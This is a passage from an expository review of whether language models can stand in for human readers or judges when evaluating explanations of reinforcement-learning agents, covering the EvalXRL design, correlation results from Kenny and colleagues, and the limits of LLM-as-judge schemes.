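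Rachum and colleagues published the design of EvalXRL in August 2026, before they had results. They intend to start with three or four methods, probably including AXIS, the system that queries a driving simulator, and to repeat every combination of environment, fault and method at least six times. Each method comes with instructions and examples, so a low score could reflect poor instructions or examples rather than a poor method. The faults are also artificial, and a language model may recognize them from its training data.

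A high score would not mean that an explanation helps people do the task. For example, "The agent receives the bonus on every pickup" is what a programmer needs to know, but it doesn't help someone trying to reach the exit.

### Language models in place of human readers

Whether language models can replace people in such tests depends partly on what researchers want to know. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) had early success in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*. They repeated a user study of two kinds of explanation with seven language models in place of the participants. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, though some did so better than others.

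Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tried 14 models on versions of five studies. None of the studies involved an RL agent. For each one, they compared the models' ranking of the explanations with the human ranking, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones:

| What the original study measured | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Interest in seeing a recommended film | 0.76 |
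| Accuracy on new cases after learning from explanations | 0.71 |
| Accuracy with an AI's advice | 0.67 |
| Improvement of a faulty or weak classifier | 0.57 |
| Willingness to act on advice after a loan rejection | 0.51 |

The overall average correlation of 0.65 is encouraging, but the three studies in the middle of the table each ranked only three conditions, and a random ranking of three has a positive correlation half the time. Also, in the study of improving a classifier, which is the closest to EvalXRL, two of the three Claude models had a correlation of −0.5.

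Kenny and colleagues explain why a model can get the order right even when its scores are wrong. Two inaccurate thermometers can still show which of two rooms is warmer, as long as the difference between their errors is smaller than the difference in temperature. In the human study of learning, people scored 63.6% with one kind of explanation and 59.0% without any. If a language model scored 20 points higher than people with the explanation and 22 points higher without it, its scores would be 83.6% and 81.0%, in the same order as people's. If it scored 25 points higher without the explanation, the order would reverse, at 83.6% and 84.0%.

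Language models are therefore most reliable where the effects on people are large, but explanations often have small effects. Models may also have too much knowledge to need the explanations. When Shu and colleagues had Qwen judge posts as if it were a participant, it was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% for people. The simulator trained on Qwen's answers produced hints that helped people much less than hints based on human decisions. In the chess puzzles, o3 also made much better use of the written descriptions than the students did.

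Using a language model as a judge is riskier still. *XAI-Arena* (2026) uses language models to assess the quality of explanations, and it cites studies in which such judgments agreed fairly well with people's. But a model that reproduces people's opinions will also reproduce their mistakes about what helps them. In the experiment with social media posts, the judge model preferred hints with a human slant for 83.6% of the AI posts, and training on its preferences led to the lowest accuracy of the four versions.

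Rachum and colleagues regard EvalXRL as a filter. They argue that a method that fails to help a language model is unlikely to help a person, while one that succeeds still needs testing on people. The treasure-map results give some reason to doubt the first claim, because people rated highly 15 messages that the simulated reader could not use well. The filter might also reject a heat map or video that people find easy to understand. Rachum and colleagues plan to compare the coding agent's verdicts with those of about 12 people with software experience, and that comparison could usefully include some of the rejected methods.
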